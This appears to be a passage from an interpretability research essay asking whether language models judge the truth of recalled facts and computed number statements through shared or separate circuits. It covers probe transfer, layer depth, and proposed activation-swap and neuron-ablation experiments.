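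In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, adding a question about correctness made the truth of two-city counts readable much later in the model, even though the statements stayed the same. Either the question changed the mechanism, or the same mechanism can produce a readable result at different depths. In both cases, the depth doesn't depend only on whether the truth is recalled or computed.

### Recall and computation, or few steps and many?

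The truth of a number comparison becomes readable early even though the numbers are given, and the truth of a five-city count becomes readable late even though the facts are remembered. The number of steps predicts both results better than the source of the inputs does.

"Number of steps" is still a rough description, because we don't know which part of a five-city count causes the trouble. Looking up five facts shouldn't take many more layers than looking up one, because the model can do it at all five city names in parallel. Keeping a total would take more layers if each addition depended on the one before it. A model could avoid that by having an attention head collect a signal from all the German cities at once, but it would still need to turn the strength of that signal into an exact number.

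The circuit studies provide similar evidence. Once Qwen2.5-7B has brought two numbers together, it takes only two layers to compare them. With three numbers, it marks at each position whether that number is the largest so far, and an attention head in a later layer combines the marks. The numbers still come from the prompt, but the extra comparison adds a stage, and the final answer forms in a later layer.

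Recall and computation may still use different parts of a model. Retrieving a city's country and adding 37 to 15 are different operations, and it would be surprising if a model used the same neurons for both. In the studies above, MLPs prepare a fact before attention picks it out, whereas attention brings two numbers together before MLPs compare them. However, this contrast comes from studies of different models, and models also differ in how they store facts.

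Finding different circuits for cities and sums would also be less informative than it sounds, because even two comparison tasks can have partly different circuits. GPT-2 small uses different parts for "smaller" than for the usual greater-than task. Its circuit for year spans recovered only 68% of its performance on a sequence of years, and Hanna and colleagues had to add one MLP and two heads to bring this up to 90%. A difference between facts and sums therefore matters only if it is larger than the differences within each kind.

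### Separate circuits with a shared output

A third possibility is that a model uses separate circuits to work out the truth of facts and number statements, but that these circuits write their results to one truth direction. Later layers could then use the result regardless of which circuit produced it. This would explain why probes transfer between facts and number statements even though the model evaluates them through different steps.

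The directions that probes learn could still look quite different. Suppose that truth moves the activation for a fact along $g + r$ and the activation for a number statement along $g + c$. Here $g$ is the shared output, $r$ is left over from recall and $c$ is left over from computation. If the three are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

$$\frac{|g|^2}{\sqrt{(|g|^2+|r|^2)(|g|^2+|c|^2)}}$$

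If $r$ and $c$ are each twice as long as $g$, the cosine is only 0.2, even though every statement uses the shared output. A low cosine therefore wouldn't rule out the hypothesis.

The transfer between facts and number statements fits this account well, and so does the finding that directions learned from numbers affected judgements of Spanish words. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, logical statements shared a direction with facts and also had directions of their own, much like $g$ and $c$.

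Qwen2.5-7B's comparison circuit shows that a model can reduce a computation to a single signal that later parts of the model use. The signal represents which number is larger, so it would be an intermediate result in judging whether a statement is true. None of these studies traces how the model gets from that signal and the word "larger" to a judgement of the whole statement.

Poor transfer to harder statements is only weak evidence against a shared output. If the model never finishes counting the German cities, it has no result to write to the shared direction, but that direction could still exist and work well for other statements.

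Part of the transfer might also come from something simpler than truth, which is whether a statement contains the answer the model predicted. After "37 + 15 =", a model that can add predicts 52, and after "The city of Paris is in", it predicts France. A probe trained on equations could learn to detect this match and would then do well on plain facts.

The results on negated facts make it unlikely that the probe only detects the answers a model predicts. After "The city of Paris is not in", models still tend to predict "France", so such a probe would score false negated statements above true ones. Suppose it had an AUROC of 1 on plain facts, 0 on negated facts and 1 on pairs joined by "and". Its average would be 0.67, but the probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on one-operation equations averaged 0.96 over these three sets. By layer 25, the signal it used already took "not" into account.

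Researchers can't determine from probe transfer whether separate circuits produce this signal for the two kinds of statement or one late mechanism produces it for both, because either would result in the same final direction. To find out, they have to interfere with the earlier steps.

### Experiments that could decide

A fair comparison would vary the source of the inputs and the number of steps independently, as the following statements would. "Zorvan" is an invented city, and an earlier sentence in the prompt places it in France.

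| Source of the inputs | Simple match | Comparison | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The city of Paris is in France. | Dortmund has more inhabitants than Essen. | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany. |
| Text | The city of Zorvan is in France. | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | Exactly 2 of these five numbers are larger than fifty. |

Researchers would keep only statements that the model judges correctly when asked, match the sets for length and confidence, and train probes at every token. If probes can first read truth at different depths in the two rows of each column, the source of the inputs matters. If they can first read it later from left to right in both rows, the steps matter. Equations whose wrong results end in the right digit could form another column, although they have no obvious counterpart that uses only memory.

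Depth would still be indirect evidence, so the next experiment would swap activations between the two kinds of statement. Take the activation $a_{\text{eq}}$ at the end of a true equation and the activation $a_{\text{city}}$ at the end of a false city statement, from the same layer, and let $w$ be a truth direction of length 1. The swap replaces only the part that lies along this direction:

$$a'_{\text{city}} = a_{\text{city}} + \big(w^\top a_{\text{eq}} - w^\top a_{\text{city}}\big)\,w$$

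If the model now labels the city statement true, it can use a truth signal from an equation to classify a factual statement. Copying the entire activation would be easier, but the result would be harder to interpret because the copy would also transfer information about the numbers and overwrite information about the city.

The swap should also work in the other direction, from facts to equations. Researchers would repeat it at each layer to find where it starts to work. The experiment needs two controls: swapping between two true statements, which should change nothing, and moving the activation the same distance along a random direction, which should have little effect.

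Swaps can show that the two tasks share an output, but not that their circuits are separate. To test for separate circuits, researchers would disable one circuit and test the other task. They could start with the twelve comparison neurons in Qwen2.5-7B from Hindupur and colleagues' work, switching them off and measuring how well the model judges number comparisons and city facts. They would then find the parts of the same model that retrieve countries, switch those off and repeat both tests.

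Both halves of the test are necessary. If the first change lowers accuracy from 98% to 60% on comparisons but only to 95% on facts, comparisons may just be more fragile, and any damage to the model might have had the same effect. If disabling the retrieval parts then lowers accuracy on facts but not on comparisons, fragility can't explain both results.

The combined results would distinguish the main hypotheses.

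| Hypothesis | Swapping truth signals in late layers | Disabling the circuit for one kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism for both | Changes the answer | Harms both kinds |
| Separate circuits, shared output | Changes the answer | Harms only that kind |
| Separate circuits, separate outputs | Has little effect | Harms only that kind |

Statements such as "Dortmund has more inhabitants than Essen" would be especially useful here. If switching off the twelve neurons harms this comparison as much as the one between sixty-one and seventy-four, the model uses the same mechanism to compare remembered and given numbers. We could then say the two kinds of truth differ only in how the model gets the numbers it compares. If it harms only the comparison between number words, the model may compare populations in another way, or it may have stored which city is larger.

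The checking experiment could be extended to facts. The models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested accepted a wrong sum if the conclusion repeated the error, because the correct total became available too late. A comparable factual mistake would be "Paris is in Spain. Jane is in Paris, so she is in Spain." If information about Paris is available in the early layers, the same models should catch this error more often than the arithmetic one. If they miss it just as often, the delay is probably not the reason they fail with sums.

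Disabling parts of a model can also mislead researchers, because other parts sometimes compensate for the disabled ones. A model that can still compare numbers without the twelve neurons might be using other parts instead, so the result wouldn't prove that the neurons had no role. Disabling larger groups of parts can reduce this problem, but a larger group is more likely to include something that the model needs for both kinds of statement.
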